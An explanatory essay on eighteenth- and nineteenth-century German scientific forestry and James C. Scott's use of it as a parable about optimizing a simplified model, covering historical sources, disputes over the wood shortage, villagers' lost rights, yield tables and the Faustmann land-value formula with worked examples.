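# German scientific forestry as a warning about optimizing a simplified model: what happened and what it shows

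## What is the story of the German forest, and what does James C. Scott claim?

Scientific forestry is the management of woodland by measurement and calculation. Officials, foresters and mathematicians in the German states, above all Prussia and Saxony, developed it between about 1765 and 1800, when their governments feared a wood shortage and wanted a dependable income from the forests they owned. They counted and measured trees and drew up tables of the timber a forest should yield. During the nineteenth century, their successors replanted large areas with spruce or pine, often in straight rows of a single species and age. Foresters in other countries, including France, India and the United States, adopted the method.

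In 1998 the Yale political scientist James C. Scott opened *Seeing Like a State*, a book about why large government schemes go wrong, with this history. In his version, the first planted crop grew splendidly, but the second did badly because the foresters had cleared away things that the trees needed but the foresters' tables left out. Writers on artificial intelligence now tell the same story as a warning about machines that pursue a simplified goal too well, and they usually connect it to proxies and Goodhart's law. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they really want, as when a school pursues exam scores instead of learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

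### The words foresters use

Foresters divide a forest into stands, which are patches uniform enough in species, age and site to manage as one unit. A pure stand, or monoculture, consists almost entirely of one tree species, while a mixed stand has two or more species in its canopy.

The rotation is the number of years from planting a stand to felling it. Foresters also use the word for the crop, so a "second rotation" is the second crop of trees on the same ground. In the late 1960s, spruce and pine made up about 70 percent of West Germany's trees and were grown on rotations of 80 to 120 years, the Munich forester Richard Plochmann told Maunder and Mason (1969) in *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann*.

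Increment is the volume of wood a stand adds per hectare per year. Site class is a grade for how well a species grows on a piece of land, and foresters usually read it from the height of the trees at a given age. If two plots of spruce are both eighty years old and one is clearly taller, the taller one is on land of a better site class for spruce. If a later crop of the same species drops a class, it is growing more slowly than the earlier crop did on the same ground.

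### From the forest to the table

Scott takes most of his facts from the historian Henry Lowood's essay "The Calculating Forester" (1991), and he openly uses them as a metaphor for how a powerful institution with a narrow purpose sees something complicated. He admits to exaggerating slightly when he writes that an early modern treasury saw one number in the forest, the revenue its timber could bring in each year.

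That number left out many uses of the forest. Villagers fed leaves to their animals, thatched with foliage, gathered fruit, made medicine and tanned hides with bark, and drew sap for resin. To show how much one species could offer, Scott quotes a seventeenth-century treatise on the elm, whose wood went into pumps, wheels, chopping blocks and coffins and whose leaves fed cattle in winter. People also grazed livestock in the forest, burned charcoal, trapped animals, worshipped there and hid there. Scott writes that the state ignored all this, but adds in a note that the historian Ramachandra Guha had told him "ignored" was too weak, because states also tried to control or stamp out the uses that got in the way.

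The new forestry developed within cameral science, a body of teaching for officials that tried to put a kingdom's finances on scientific principles. Foresters had previously used a crude rule of dividing the forest into plots of roughly equal size, one for each year in the trees' growth cycle, and cutting one plot a year. A finance minister could not plan on the result, because maps were poor, the big valuable trees grew unevenly across the land, and measures of volume were rough. Felling had also depleted many old forests of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden, and the regrowth was disappointing. Officials worried about revenue and about peasants poaching firewood in large numbers, which is one reason states held competitions to design a more efficient stove.

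Johann Gottlieb Beckmann made the first attempt at precise measurement that Scott describes. On a carefully surveyed sample plot, Beckmann's assistants walked side by side, each with a box of nails in five colours, one for each size class of tree. They had trained to judge the classes by eye, and they put a nail of the matching colour in every tree. Each man started with a known number of nails, so he could count the trees by subtracting the nails he had left. If he set out with 200 nails of one colour and came back with 60, he had marked 140 trees of that size. Because Beckmann had picked the plot as typical, the foresters could scale the count up to the whole forest and use a price for each class to estimate how much money it would bring in.

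After counting trees by size, foresters still needed to know how much wood a tree of each size held. Mathematicians started from the volume of a cone to calculate the saleable wood in a standard tree (*Normalbaum*), an idealized tree of a given size class. They checked the figures on real trees. One method was to put the wood in a barrel of known volume, fill the barrel with measured amounts of water, and subtract the water's volume from the barrel's to get the volume of the wood. This work produced large tables, arranged by the size and age of trees growing under normal conditions. With the tables and a few field tests, a forester could estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield without walking through most of it.

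Scott finds a paradox here. Only by looking at commercial wood and nothing else could anyone take in the whole forest at once.

### From the table to the forest

Up to this point the foresters had only produced a selective description of the forest. Scott's argument centers on their next step, growing forests that resembled that description. They cleared underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight lines. Lowood, whom Scott quotes, says that such practices eventually "transformed the Normalbaum from abstraction to reality."

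The Forest History Society (2023) credits Georg Hartig and Heinrich Cotta, two founders of German forestry, with developing clear-cutting with fixed rotation ages, much as a farmer runs a field. This produced large geometric blocks of pure conifers. The Society also notes, however, that Hartig and Cotta recommended spruce and pine monocultures for degraded land, and that in 1808 Hartig published eight rules for letting beech forests regenerate naturally.

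Scott acknowledges that the planted forest had advantages. A fairly unskilled crew could run it from a short list of written rules. Logs of even length and width sold easily, and the forester could predict how many there would be. With so many variables held constant, he could also test the effect of fertilizer, rainfall or weeding. Scott calls it the nearest thing to a forest laboratory that anyone could imagine at the time. Neatness came to be valued for its own sake. A superior might inspect a forest as an officer inspects troops, and a guard got into trouble if his beat was untidy.

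Scott also says that nobody ever carried out the plan in full. Fire, storms, insects and terrain interfered, and people living nearby went on grazing animals and taking wood. He claims the scheme still partly succeeded in imposing its pattern on the real forest.

Foresters favoured Norway spruce, which is hardy, grows fast and gives valuable wood. According to Scott, they first planted it to restore overexploited mixed forest, but the first rotation was so profitable that hardly anyone tried to bring the mixture back. Conifers replaced old forests, about three quarters of which were broadleaf. Peasants lost their grazing and much else. For the foresters' purposes, though, the first crop was a great success. It reversed the decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the time between harvests. Since a rotation could take eighty years, this success lasted a long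 time.

German scientific forestry also spread abroad. Gifford Pinchot, later chief forester of the United States, trained at the French school at Nancy, which followed a German-style curriculum. The British hired a German, Dietrich Brandes, to manage the forests of India and Burma. Scott judges that German forestry science dominated the field everywhere by the end of the nineteenth century. He notes that a rival German school favoured mixed forests, but foreigners copied its opponents' version because that version made early profits.

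### The second crop

Scott writes that the trouble became obvious only after foresters had planted conifers on the same ground a second time. He gives two kinds of explanation.

One reason growth later fell was that the soil became less fertile. The first spruce crop had grown so well partly because it drew on fertility that the old mixed forest had built up over a very long time. Scott compares this to mining, because the trees used up that fertility and did little to replace it. Foresters made the problem worse by clearing away fallen branches and dead trees, which would have rotted into new soil and which sheltered many insects, birds and mammals that help to make it.

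The monoculture was also riskier. Trees of one age and one species tend to blow down together in a storm, and an insect that specializes in spruce finds an unbroken supply of it. Foresters then had to spend heavily on fertilizers, insecticides and fungicides. Scott likens the mixed forest to a merchant who sends out many ships of different designs, some of which will reach port whatever the weather, and the monoculture to a merchant who stakes everything on one design. He says a new word, *Waldsterben* (forest death), entered the German language to describe the worst cases.

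German foresters saw the damage early and tried to repair it through what they called forest hygiene. They put up nesting boxes to replace the hollow trees where woodpeckers and owls had lived. They raised ant colonies and placed them in the woods, where local schoolchildren tended them, and they reintroduced several species of spider. Scott credits the foresters as pioneers but finds the effort a little absurd. They were trying to recreate the effects of a diverse forest by hand while continuing to plant a single species of conifer.

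### Where the 20 to 30 percent comes from

Scott relies on one passage by Plochmann for the decline itself. Plochmann writes that many pure stands grew excellently in the first generation but showed "an amazing retrogression" in the second, and that the damage took about a century to show clearly. Plochmann calls a drop of one or two site classes over two or three generations of pure spruce "a well known and frequently observed fact," amounting to "a production loss of 20 to 30 percent."

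In a note, Scott restores the sentences he had cut, which explain the mechanism. Spruce roots are normally shallow, but the first spruces planted where hardwoods had stood could root more deeply by following the channels left by the old roots. By the second generation the soil had compacted, so the roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients. The first crop had also inherited mild humus from the hardwoods. Spruce cannot make such humus because its needles rot slowly, so a layer of raw, acid humus builds up. The acids leach the soil and impoverish the life in it, which slows the rotting further and makes the layer thicken faster. Plochmann adds that pine plantations go through much the same process.

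Scott took the quotation from a secondary source. He cites pages 24 and 25 of the German forester Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (School of Forestry, Oregon State University, 1968), but explains in a note that he found the words in *The Redesigned Forest* (1988), a polemic by Chris Maser, an American critic of plantation forestry. Scott also consulted David Smith of Yale, who wrote a standard work on silviculture (the growing and tending of forests), and says that Smith confirmed the pattern.

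Plochmann was a competent witness, but the passage Scott quotes is limited evidence. Plochmann had studied forestry at Munich just after the war, worked in the woods in Canada, and spent six years on the university's staff before moving to the forest service. But *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968) is a 52-page booklet on the forestry of a whole country, and the quoted passage contains no trial plot, region or measurement. In it, Plochmann reports what foresters knew, or believed they knew. He writes of "two or three generations" of spruce, while Scott says in another note that the results of a third rotation are not yet in for most forests today.

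Scott's text also contains a small error in a bracketed note, which explains site classes as grades of timber quality. Site classes grade land by how well a species grows on it, so Plochmann's claim is about how much wood the land produced, not the quality of that wood.

In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann objects to pure plantations, above all of spruce, outside the places where the species naturally grows. He did not oppose pure stands in general. In May 1969 he told Maunder and Mason that German foresters had been wrong to plant Douglas fir, an American species, in small groups among beech and spruce, because the firs outgrew their neighbours and blew down in the first good storm. Douglas fir from the West Coast naturally forms large pure stands after fires, and he wanted Germans to plant it in such stands. He recommended mixing Japanese larch with beech to protect the soil.

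### Legibility, and Scott's four conditions

Scott says the foresters wanted legibility, which means arranging people or nature so that a central office can record and manage them. He introduces the idea with a beehive. To take honey from an old straw hive, the keeper usually had to drive off the bees and often destroyed the colony. A modern hive has removable frames and a screen that keeps the queen from laying eggs in the upper part, so the keeper can inspect the colony, estimate the honey and take just enough. Permanent surnames, uniform weights and measures, and land registers similarly help a state record and manage its population. Scott compares these tools to abridged maps, which show only what interests the official. A state can also force the land to match such a map, as it did with the forest.

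His book is mainly about human catastrophes such as Soviet collectivization and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. He argues that a full disaster of this type needs four things together:

- an administrative ordering of nature and society, which makes them legible;
- what he calls high modernism, an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign life on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state willing to use its full force to carry out the design;
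- a civil society too weak to resist.

The forest illustrates the first of these. Scott describes such simplifications as ordinary tools of government, and says the records that help a state tax and conscript people also help it fight epidemics and relieve the poor. He grants that almost any analysis needs some abstraction. He calls a single yardstick an invaluable tool for people who remember what it leaves out, and sees a problem only when it crowds out every other consideration. He is more cautious about nature than many who retell his account. He notes that single-species stands do occur in the wild, usually under constrained conditions, and that a simplified system may be fairly stable where the challenges it faces are modest and predictable.

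Understanding Society's *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post on *Seeing Like a State*, interprets Scott as an opponent of authoritarian power, not of science or modernity. The introduction to Scott's *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* places him closer to the free-market economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek because his work supports their case against central planning, though it acknowledges that he rejects the association. Scott writes that large firms and markets also make the world uniform, but that for capitalists the simplification has to be profitable. He describes the foresters' reasoning as "virtually identical with the logic of commercial exploitation."

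Scott's remedy is to make room for practical knowledge, the skill that people gain from doing something in a particular place and can rarely write down in full. He calls it by the Greek word *mētis*. His rules of thumb for planners are to take small steps and look at the result of each before taking the next, to prefer changes they can undo, to expect surprises, and to expect that people who come later will improve on the design.

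### What can be checked

Without the metaphor, Scott's account of the forest rests on six claims that evidence could support or overturn.

1. The forests that the foresters replaced were diverse old growth, about three quarters of it broadleaf.
2. Foresters planted uniform stands in order to make the forest legible, so that officials could count it, manage it and forecast its yield from an office.
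3. The second crop of conifers grew clearly worse than the first, with a loss that Plochmann puts at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations.
4. The cause was the simplification itself: the first crop used up soil capital that the old forest had stored, and the loss of diversity kept the soil from recovering and exposed the trees to storms and pests.
5. *Waldsterben* was the German name for the worst cases of this decline.
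6. The German method spread across the world and became the standard form of forestry by the end of the nineteenth century.

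## What did the planted forests replace, and who lost by it?

In 1750 people were using Germany's forests, and in many places had worn them down. Some of the land where foresters later grew spruce and pine had hardly any trees left. This matters for Scott's story because a planted crop can be judged a failure only by comparison with what it replaced, and a spruce stand is much more likely to be an improvement on a stripped heath than on an ancient wood of oak and beech.

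### The forest around 1750

Farmers across Europe used woodland almost as an extra field, according to *Woodlands*, Grewe's (2011) overview of European forest history. Cattle, horses, goats and sheep fed among the broadleaf trees, and pigs ate the acorns and beechnuts. People burned patches of woodland and grew crops in the ash for a while. In many regions, Grewe writes, these uses mattered almost more to country people than felling trees did.

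Livestock also affected which trees grew. Oak needs a lot of light, so it thrived where grazing kept the wood open, while beech, which tolerates shade, became rarer there. Grazing might therefore explain the oaks in an old oak wood. It also opened up clearings, whose edges held far more kinds of tree than the dark conifer stands of the nineteenth century. Eighteenth-century surveyors often could not decide whether they were looking at a very thin forest or a pasture with some trees on it.

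The review *Forest History* puts the first peak of human pressure on forests in large parts of Europe at about 1000 to 1300, with more clearing afterwards for building, glassmaking, charcoal, mining and smelting. If "old growth" means forest that people had mostly left alone, the settled parts of Germany cannot have had much of it by 1750.

Where people felled heavily and then burned or grazed the land, the woodland often could not grow back. Many European heaths formed this way. Trees grow so slowly that several generations could strip a wood without anyone noticing much change in their lifetime.

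Raking did damage that was harder to see. Farmers gathered fallen leaves, bedded their animals on them and spread the mixture of leaves and dung on their fields. Leaves contain nutrients that the tree has drawn from the soil, and these return to the roots if the leaves rot where they fall. Raking every year moved those nutrients out of the forest soil and into the farmers' rye.

Scott argues that the second crop grew poorly because the first had used up the old forest's stored fertility. That explanation depends on this history. It would still hold for a wood that had only been overcut, since a wood can lose its big trees and keep much of its humus. But a wood that farmers had raked for generations had much less fertility left for a first crop, which is why litter raking is a rival explanation of poor growth. On a heath, the stored fertility might already have gone before anyone planted a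 spruce.

Scott partly grants the point when he says that foresters first planted spruce to restore overexploited woodland. Yet readers of his book remember the contrast between a rich old forest and a bare plantation. He is right that the earlier woods were more varied, though this was partly because people used them so heavily.

Replacing broadleaf woods with spruce was one of several courses foresters took. In some places they used conifers to restore poor land. In the second half of the eighteenth century, Prussian foresters scattered pine cones to seed wastes and sand barrens, and others planted pine to hold down drifting dunes. Elsewhere conifers were already growing. The pine forests that Frederick the Great ordered foresters to divide into yearly felling areas in 1740 had not been planted on a scientific plan. In western Germany, foresters had by 1790 worked out how to renew beech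 from its own seed, felling the old trees in stages so that they sheltered the young ones.

### Carlowitz and the lasting supply

The idea of a permanent timber supply is older than the forestry that Scott describes. The text usually cited as its founding work is *Sylvicultura oeconomica* (1713) by Hans Carl von Carlowitz, an official in Saxony, where silver smelters burned great quantities of wood. He called for "eine continuierliche beständige und nachhaltende Nutzung", a continuous, steady and lasting use. Much of the book is practical advice, such as how to collect and store seed and how to prepare seedbeds, which he wanted done as if for carrots. *Nachhaltigkeit*, now the German word for sustainability, comes from his word *nachhaltend*. Foresters came to use it to mean a sustained yield, which is cutting no more than grows back so that the supply never stops.

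Warde (2011), in the essay *The Invention of Sustainability*, finds the term already in use in the 1650s, so Carlowitz did not invent it. The noun's date is less certain. Lotz (2016), in *Debating the Future Prospects of Resource Supply*, points to a book that Georg Hartig published in 1804, while Warde, in a later book with the same title as his essay, says the word was established by the middle of the eighteenth century.

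Lotz reports that the historian Richard Hölzl, in *Historicizing Sustainability* (2010), criticized publications that cite Carlowitz and other early figures to present the history of forest science as one coherent success. The science was not purely German, either. In *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers*, an article about the exchange of forestry knowledge between countries, Hölzl points out that publishers brought out German translations of the French forestry writer Duhamel du Monceau between 1762 and 1766.

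The idea took hold in places like Saxony because of their geography. Before the railways, timber was too heavy to haul more than a very short distance overland. Ports that ran short could import it, but towns with neither a harbour nor a river fit for floating logs depended on the nearest hills for wood. Lotz argues that these towns had to manage their woods sustainably. He finds many medieval records of inland communities that did so to keep a steady supply. On his account, forest science later standardized this local knowledge and narrowed the aim to a continuous supply of particular products, mainly building timber and wood for charcoal.

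Warde is more cautious about crediting villagers with the idea of sustainability. He began his research assuming that peasants must have been preoccupied with it, then wondered why they never talked about it. Their disputes over woods and pastures were about fair shares and respectability. Their rules could protect a wood without anyone intending to protect nature. The worry that a whole society might use up what it depends on came from rulers concerned about grain, wood and revenue. Warde finds that it became an urgent public question only after the 1740s.

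Lotz and Warde disagree less than they seem to, because Lotz describes what villagers did and Warde describes what people said and wrote. Both accounts are consistent with villages having looked after their woods quite well before any official had a theory of how to do it.

### Was wood running out?

German rulers justified their new control over forests by citing *Holznot*, a dire shortage of wood. Historians still disagree about how real the shortage was.

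For a long time foresters wrote the history of forestry themselves. Hölzl and Oosthoek, in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*, describe a "classical" forest history that developed within the profession in the nineteenth century. It commonly presented scientific forestry as the necessary result of overexploitation, and the expert as the only person who could secure the wood supply. In the 1970s and 1980s historians, especially in England, began to reject this account. According to a project description at the Rachel Carson Center, an environmental research institute in Munich, they saw traditional management as a coherent system that produced what people needed at the time, and thought talk of a wood famine served to justify the new forestry.

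The German historian Joachim Radkau is a leading doubter of the claim that Germany was running out of wood. His *Wood and Forestry in German History* (1996) lists the environmental significance of the many wood famine alarms among the field's open questions. According to Jared Farmer's review of Radkau's *Wood* (2013), animals under the old regime grazed among trees that people cut for firewood and charcoal, and user rights, wood courts and local hierarchies governed who took what. States replaced this with a guarded "high forest" of tall timber on long rotations. Radkau therefore calls the famine an institutional crisis rather than an ecological one, because the system for sharing wood broke down.

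Several facts support the doubters. Rulers in central Europe, even the most minor, were already complaining about deforestation in the sixteenth century to justify the hundreds of forest regulations they issued. Grewe judges that the complaints served mainly to establish the ruler's control. Financial crises usually triggered the later forest reforms of the Napoleonic era, and the new forest offices usually answered to the ministry of finance.

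Rising wood prices are weaker evidence of disappearing trees than they seem. One seller, or a few, often controlled the local market, so the price could climb because little wood came up for sale while demand grew, even if plenty still stood in the forest.

Rulers who wanted money could still be right that the woods were being overused. Grewe considers it indisputable that people were gradually overusing them, and the heaths are hard to explain otherwise. He thinks most cases involved both greed for control and real overuse, and that only a close look at each place can show which mattered more.

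Before the railways, timber was so expensive to move overland that one valley could run short while trees in another stood unsold. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether Germany as a whole had a wood shortage in that period. A national shortage did come later, from the 1860s, when scientific forestry was long established. German forests could not meet industrial demand, and the country relied on imports, mainly from the Baltic.

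### What villagers lost

The old system already excluded people. Most rights to use a wood belonged to a defined group, such as the full citizens of a town or the members of a cooperative, who tried to keep newcomers out. From the late eighteenth century the forest authorities went further and tried to exclude farmers altogether. They called grazing and litter gathering *Nebennutzungen*, "peripheral uses", because they considered them secondary to the authorities' own use of the forest.

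For a household with little land, losing the forest meant losing summer grazing for the cow, winter fodder and manure for the field. Prosperous farmers could buy fodder, fertilizer and coal instead, but poor ones often had to keep taking what they needed from the forest, which was now illegal. Grewe describes the result as the criminalization of the rural lower classes. From the end of the eighteenth century, people in many parts of Europe also had to buy firewood, and even villages that owned their woods gave away less of it.

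Country people fought the authorities' measures in a wave of lawsuits over ownership and rights of use. The quarrel over woodland was much older, and had been a prominent grievance in the German Peasants' War of the 1520s. Many people ignored the rules, and Grewe writes that in many territories the fines for forest offences brought in more money than the sale of wood.

The conflict reached the newspapers in 1842, when Karl Marx, then a young journalist in Cologne, attacked a bill that the Rhineland's provincial assembly had debated. The bill would have treated gathering fallen wood as theft.

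Many villages gained from the change by selling wood at public auction and using the proceeds to pay for schools, wells, roads and fire brigades. The whole village could benefit from these, but the loss of free firewood fell hardest on the families who could least afford to buy it.

Planting conifers helped foresters keep farmers out, because dense conifer stands offered their animals little or nothing to graze. Grewe gives this as one of the reasons foresters favoured conifers, so excluding farmers was part of the purpose of the planting. Scott mostly treats the peasants' losses as a side effect of planting for timber, although his note on the word "ignored" allows for more than that.

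Foresters also had a better reason for uniformity. In a wood with trees of every age and species, it was very hard to prove that people were taking too much, while in an even-aged stand of one species, overcutting showed at once. This supports Scott's claim that foresters wanted a forest they could read from an office, but it also means uniformity protected the timber supply from gradual overcutting, including by the forest's owner.

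Germany could have chosen differently. French foresters admired tall timber as much as German foresters did, but French governments needed the goodwill of rural people. Much of France kept its coppice, woodland that people cut every few years and let regrow from the stumps, because it suited rural users better.

In Germany the protests faded from the mid-nineteenth century. By then coal was replacing firewood, artificial fertilizer was replacing forest litter, and many of the rural poor had left for the cities or America. Grewe finds that foresters could often enforce the new rules only once people depended less on the woods.

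### How fast the conifers came

Forest plans changed much faster than the trees did. By 1790 the forester von Wedell had brought about 800,000 acres of Silesia, then a Prussian province, under a working system of planned felling. But until the Napoleonic period most states had too few foresters to enforce much, and Grewe dates the new landscape, with its sharp line between forest and field, to the century between 1750 and 1850. Warde adds that throughout the early modern period landlords were much better placed than central governments to alter the land, so the state did not create the new forest alone. By 1844 the shift was clear enough for Carl Heinrich Edmund von Berg, soon to direct Saxony's forestry academy, to publish a book on how spruce and pine were displacing the broadleaf forests of northern Germany.

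If Scott's figure for the old forests and Plochmann's for West Germany in the late 1960s are both right, the broadleaf share fell from about 75 percent to 30 percent or less in under two centuries, or roughly two rotations. The naturally pine-rich plains of Brandenburg lay outside West Germany, so they did not lower the later share.

That is a huge change, but it overstates how much broadleaf forest people cleared for conifers. Hölzl and Oosthoek note that forest cover in the German states was among the first in Europe to stop shrinking and start growing again, and some of the new forest stood on former heath and waste. Suppose a district has 100 hectares of forest, 75 of them broadleaf. If foresters plant 50 hectares of pine on the heath next door, the broadleaf share drops to half even though they cleared no broadleaf forest.

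## What exactly did German foresters try to maximize?

German foresters argued for more than a century about what to maximize, though retellings often give them a single goal, usually timber or revenue. Georg Hartig wanted the largest volume of wood that a forest could deliver year after year. Other foresters wanted the highest forest rent, the average yearly net income from the whole forest. Their opponents wanted the highest soil rent, the return on the land after interest. These goals lead to different felling ages, and a poor second crop matters more under some than others, so a claim that the foresters failed should specify the goal.

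All of them worked with the same tools, which German foresters had mostly built between about 1760 and 1820.

### From one tree to a whole forest

Henry Lowood's "The Calculating Forester", the essay Scott relied on, appeared in *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), edited by Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider. Lowood writes that around 1750 most foresters guessed the wood in a tree from a stack piled to chest height, and commonly took a tree's value to be proportional to its diameter. But if two trunks are equally tall and one is twice as thick, the thicker one holds about four times as much wood, so a forester who charged double for it gave away half its value.

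Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor who later ran the forest department at Ilmenau, argued for the cone formula instead. Heinrich Wilhelm Döbel, a respected writer of the older school, thought such precision was pointless, "since you don't measure wood like you do gold."

Firewood was harder to measure because buyers paid by the stack, and a stack is partly air. Oettelt measured a stack as accurately as he could, had it chopped into small pieces, measured each piece and added up the results. After repeated tests, he concluded that a typical stack of about 110 cubic feet contained 14 to 18 cubic feet of empty space. By 1812 Johann Wilhelm Hossfeld, a mathematics teacher at several forestry schools, had replaced the water in the barrel method with sand.

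Heinrich Cotta distrusted the use of cones to estimate a tree's volume, because branches and crooked stems made real trees too different from them. He thought the only sure method was to cut a tree up and measure it, but for everyday work he preferred a trained eye and a printed table. Foresters trained their assistants to recall the right table entry when they saw a tree, on the principle that trees of the same height have the same volume. Foresters thus came to see real trees in terms of the standard tree, which had begun as a device for calculation.

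Foresters continued to estimate whole forests from sample plots, as Beckmann had done. Hossfeld argued that counting a whole forest might take one man several years, while a mathematician could get a useful formula from a dozen or so careful observations. Cotta assumed that individual differences would cancel out in the total, and he was right about many kinds of error. A forester who judges some trees slightly too big and others slightly too small will come close to the true total over ten thousand trees. But errors in the same direction do not cancel. If the sample plot lies on better soil than the rest of the forest, the estimate for the whole forest will be too high.

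Hartig, who was more dogmatic than Cotta, told foresters to leave out "arbitrary" details of nature that might distract from the assessment.

### How a yield table joins many stands into one

To work out how much wood he can cut in forty years, a forester needs a yield table, which lists the volume a stand should hold at each age on each site class. A count of the wood standing today is not enough. No one could watch a single stand for a century to make such a table, so foresters measured stands of different ages on similar land within the same few years and treated them as stages in the growth of one stand.

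Suppose a forester finds four spruce stands on land of the same site class. The 40-year-old stand holds 200 cubic metres of wood per hectare, the 60-year-old 400, the 80-year-old 560 and the 100-year-old 670. (These numbers are invented.) He treats the four volumes as those of a single stand at different ages. He therefore expects a 60-year-old stand to gain 160 cubic metres per hectare over the next twenty years, an average increment of 8 a year.

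Using stands of different ages to predict growth works if today's young stands will grow as today's old stands did. Sorting the stands by site class helps because it keeps foresters from plotting a young stand from poor land on the same growth curve as an old stand from rich land. According to Lowood, the early tables accounted for soil quality but mostly left out regional differences.

The method is weakest where the soil changes from one crop to the next. If the 80-year-old spruces were the first on their ground and grew on soil built up by a beech forest, while the 40-year-old spruces are a second crop on soil that the first crop made worse, the forester's table combines two different histories and overestimates how well the younger stand will grow. When that stand later falls behind, he can conclude that the land was of a lower site class all along. The decline that Plochmann reported,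 a drop of one or two site classes, could therefore easily look like a correction to the records. To distinguish land that has become worse from land that was always poor, foresters have to measure the same plots for decades. German research stations began to do this systematically in the 1870s, about a century after the first tables.

### The normal forest and the yearly cut

Hartig stated the system's aim as a rule: "always deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood." The word "constant" matters as much as "greatest". A forest in which every tree is 50 years old may be full of wood, but it cannot supply the same amount every year, because all the trees mature at the same time.

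The foresters' answer was the normal forest. In a normal forest of 80 hectares with a rotation of 80 years, one hectare is one year old, the next is two years old, and so on up to 80. Each winter the forester fells the oldest hectare, which gives 560 cubic metres according to the table above, and replants it. The other hectares have each aged a year, so the forest looks exactly as it did a year before. He can do this forever, because each year he removes as much wood as the whole forest grows.

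Such a forest has to hold a set amount of standing wood, called the normal stock. If volume rose evenly with age, the average hectare would hold half of 560 cubic metres, or 280, and the 80 hectares would hold 22,400. Young trees put on wood slowly, so the true figure is somewhat lower, but this estimate is close enough to show how the stock worked as a target.

No real forest had equal areas of every age, so foresters needed a rule for moving the forest they had toward the one they wanted. A common rule set the yearly cut as follows:

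cut = increment + (actual stock − normal stock) / adjustment period

Suppose the 80 hectares grow 560 cubic metres a year but hold only 16,000, which is 6,400 short of the target of 22,400, because earlier owners cut too much. To make up the shortfall over 40 years, the forester must leave 160 cubic metres of each year's growth standing, so he cuts 400. If the forest instead held 28,800, it would have too much old timber, and he would cut 720 a year to remove the surplus over the same period. When a forest is short of timber, a shorter adjustment period corrects it sooner but leaves less for whoever lives on the income in the meantime.

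The rule guards against running out of wood by lowering the permitted cut when the measured increment falls. But it doesn't prevent a slow decline. If each crop grows more slowly than the last, a forester could follow the rule and still cut less wood every decade.

Lowood reproduces a fold-out table in which Hartig used such calculations to schedule fellings into the twenty-first century. Foresters kept a wood budget, which compared the cut with what the forest could bear, and a money budget for the treasury. Cotta published an example in which an irregular patchwork of woods became a neat chessboard over decades. With this layout, a forester could arrange the order of felling so that older stands sheltered younger ones from the prevailing wind. Cotta doubted that anyone could predict so much, since growth depended on "a thousand accidental events," and his system let the forester adjust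 the plan to local conditions.

A normal forest requires stands of known age, but they do not have to be spruce. A forester can build a normal forest from beech, or from mixed stands if he can predict their growth.

### What is bare land worth?

Volume is an awkward goal for an owner who has to pay for planting now and wait sixty or a hundred years for the income. In 1849 the forester Martin Faustmann published the calculation that economists still use for this problem. It gives the value of bare land whose owner will plant, fell and replant timber on it forever. *From 1849 back to 1788* (Helmedag, 2018) notes that an owner would need this figure to claim compensation for permanently ruined land.

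The formula uses the price p of a cubic metre of wood, the volume V(T) of wood per hectare at age T, the cost c of planting a hectare, and the yearly interest rate r.

For a single crop, the owner spends c on planting and sells the wood T years later for pV(T). If he had lent the planting money instead, it would have grown to c(1 + r)^T by then. So his profit, counted at felling, is pV(T) − c(1 + r)^T.

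He then replants and earns the same profit again after 2T years, after 3T years, and so on without end. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because a smaller sum lent out now would grow to the same amount. To find today's value of the profit due in T years, he divides it by (1 + r)^T. For the next crop he divides by that number twice, and for the one after that three times. If q stands for (1 + r)^T, the whole series of profits is worth the profit from one crop multiplied by 1/q + 1/q² + 1/q³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(q − 1). The result is the Faustmann formula:

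land value = (pV(T) − c(1 + r)^T) / ((1 + r)^T − 1)

Assume that wood from the invented yield table sells for 50 euros per cubic metre, planting costs 2,000 euros per hectare and interest is 3 percent. After a rotation of 60 years, the 400 cubic metres sell for 20,000 euros. Over the same period, the planting money would have grown about 5.89 times, to 11,783 euros. That leaves a profit of 8,217 euros, and dividing by 4.89 gives a land value of about 1,680 euros.

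A buyer can check that 1,680 euros is a fair price for the land. With 2,000 euros for planting, he spends 3,680 in all. If he invested that money at 3 percent a year, it would grow to about 21,680 euros in sixty years. If he buys the land and plants trees instead, he ends up with timber worth 20,000 euros and land still worth 1,680, which is the same total.

The same calculation gives the values for the other rotations. The table below also gives two rival measures, average yearly growth (volume divided by rotation length in years) and forest rent (sale price minus planting cost, divided by rotation length).

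| Rotation (years) | Wood at felling (m³/ha) | Average growth (m³/ha a year) | Forest rent (€/ha a year) | Land value at 3% (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 200 | 5.0 | 200 | 1,540 |
| 60 | 400 | 6.7 | 300 | 1,680 |
| 80 | 560 | 7.0 | 325 | 700 |
| 100 | 670 | 6.7 | 315 | −270 |

An owner who wants the most wood or the most income per year fells the trees at 80 years, while one who wants the highest return on the land fells them at 60. At 100 years the land value is negative, so a buyer who insisted on earning 3 percent would not take the land for that purpose even for free.

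The difference comes from the cost of waiting. Between the ages of 60 and 80, the timber on a hectare rises in value from 20,000 to 28,000 euros, but this is a yearly return of only about 1.6 percent on the trees and land together. Between 40 and 60 the return is 3.1 percent, just above the rate the owner could earn elsewhere. He therefore fells the stand when its yearly gain in value no longer covers the interest on the trees and land.

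The answer therefore depends heavily on the interest rate. At 2 percent, the same land is worth about 5,890 euros with a 60-year rotation. At 4 percent, a 60-year rotation loses money, and the best of the four choices is felling at 40 years, which makes the land worth barely 100 euros.

A high interest rate also makes slow-growing broadleaf trees look less profitable. If an owner spends 2,000 euros per hectare planting oak and fells it after 150 years, the timber must fetch about 168,500 euros per hectare to repay the planting cost at 3 percent interest. Measured by forest rent, the same oak would need to fetch only 50,750 euros to match the best spruce rotation. So a forester could justify converting an oak wood to spruce by either measure, but the case looks far stronger when he charges interest.

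### What if later crops grow worse?

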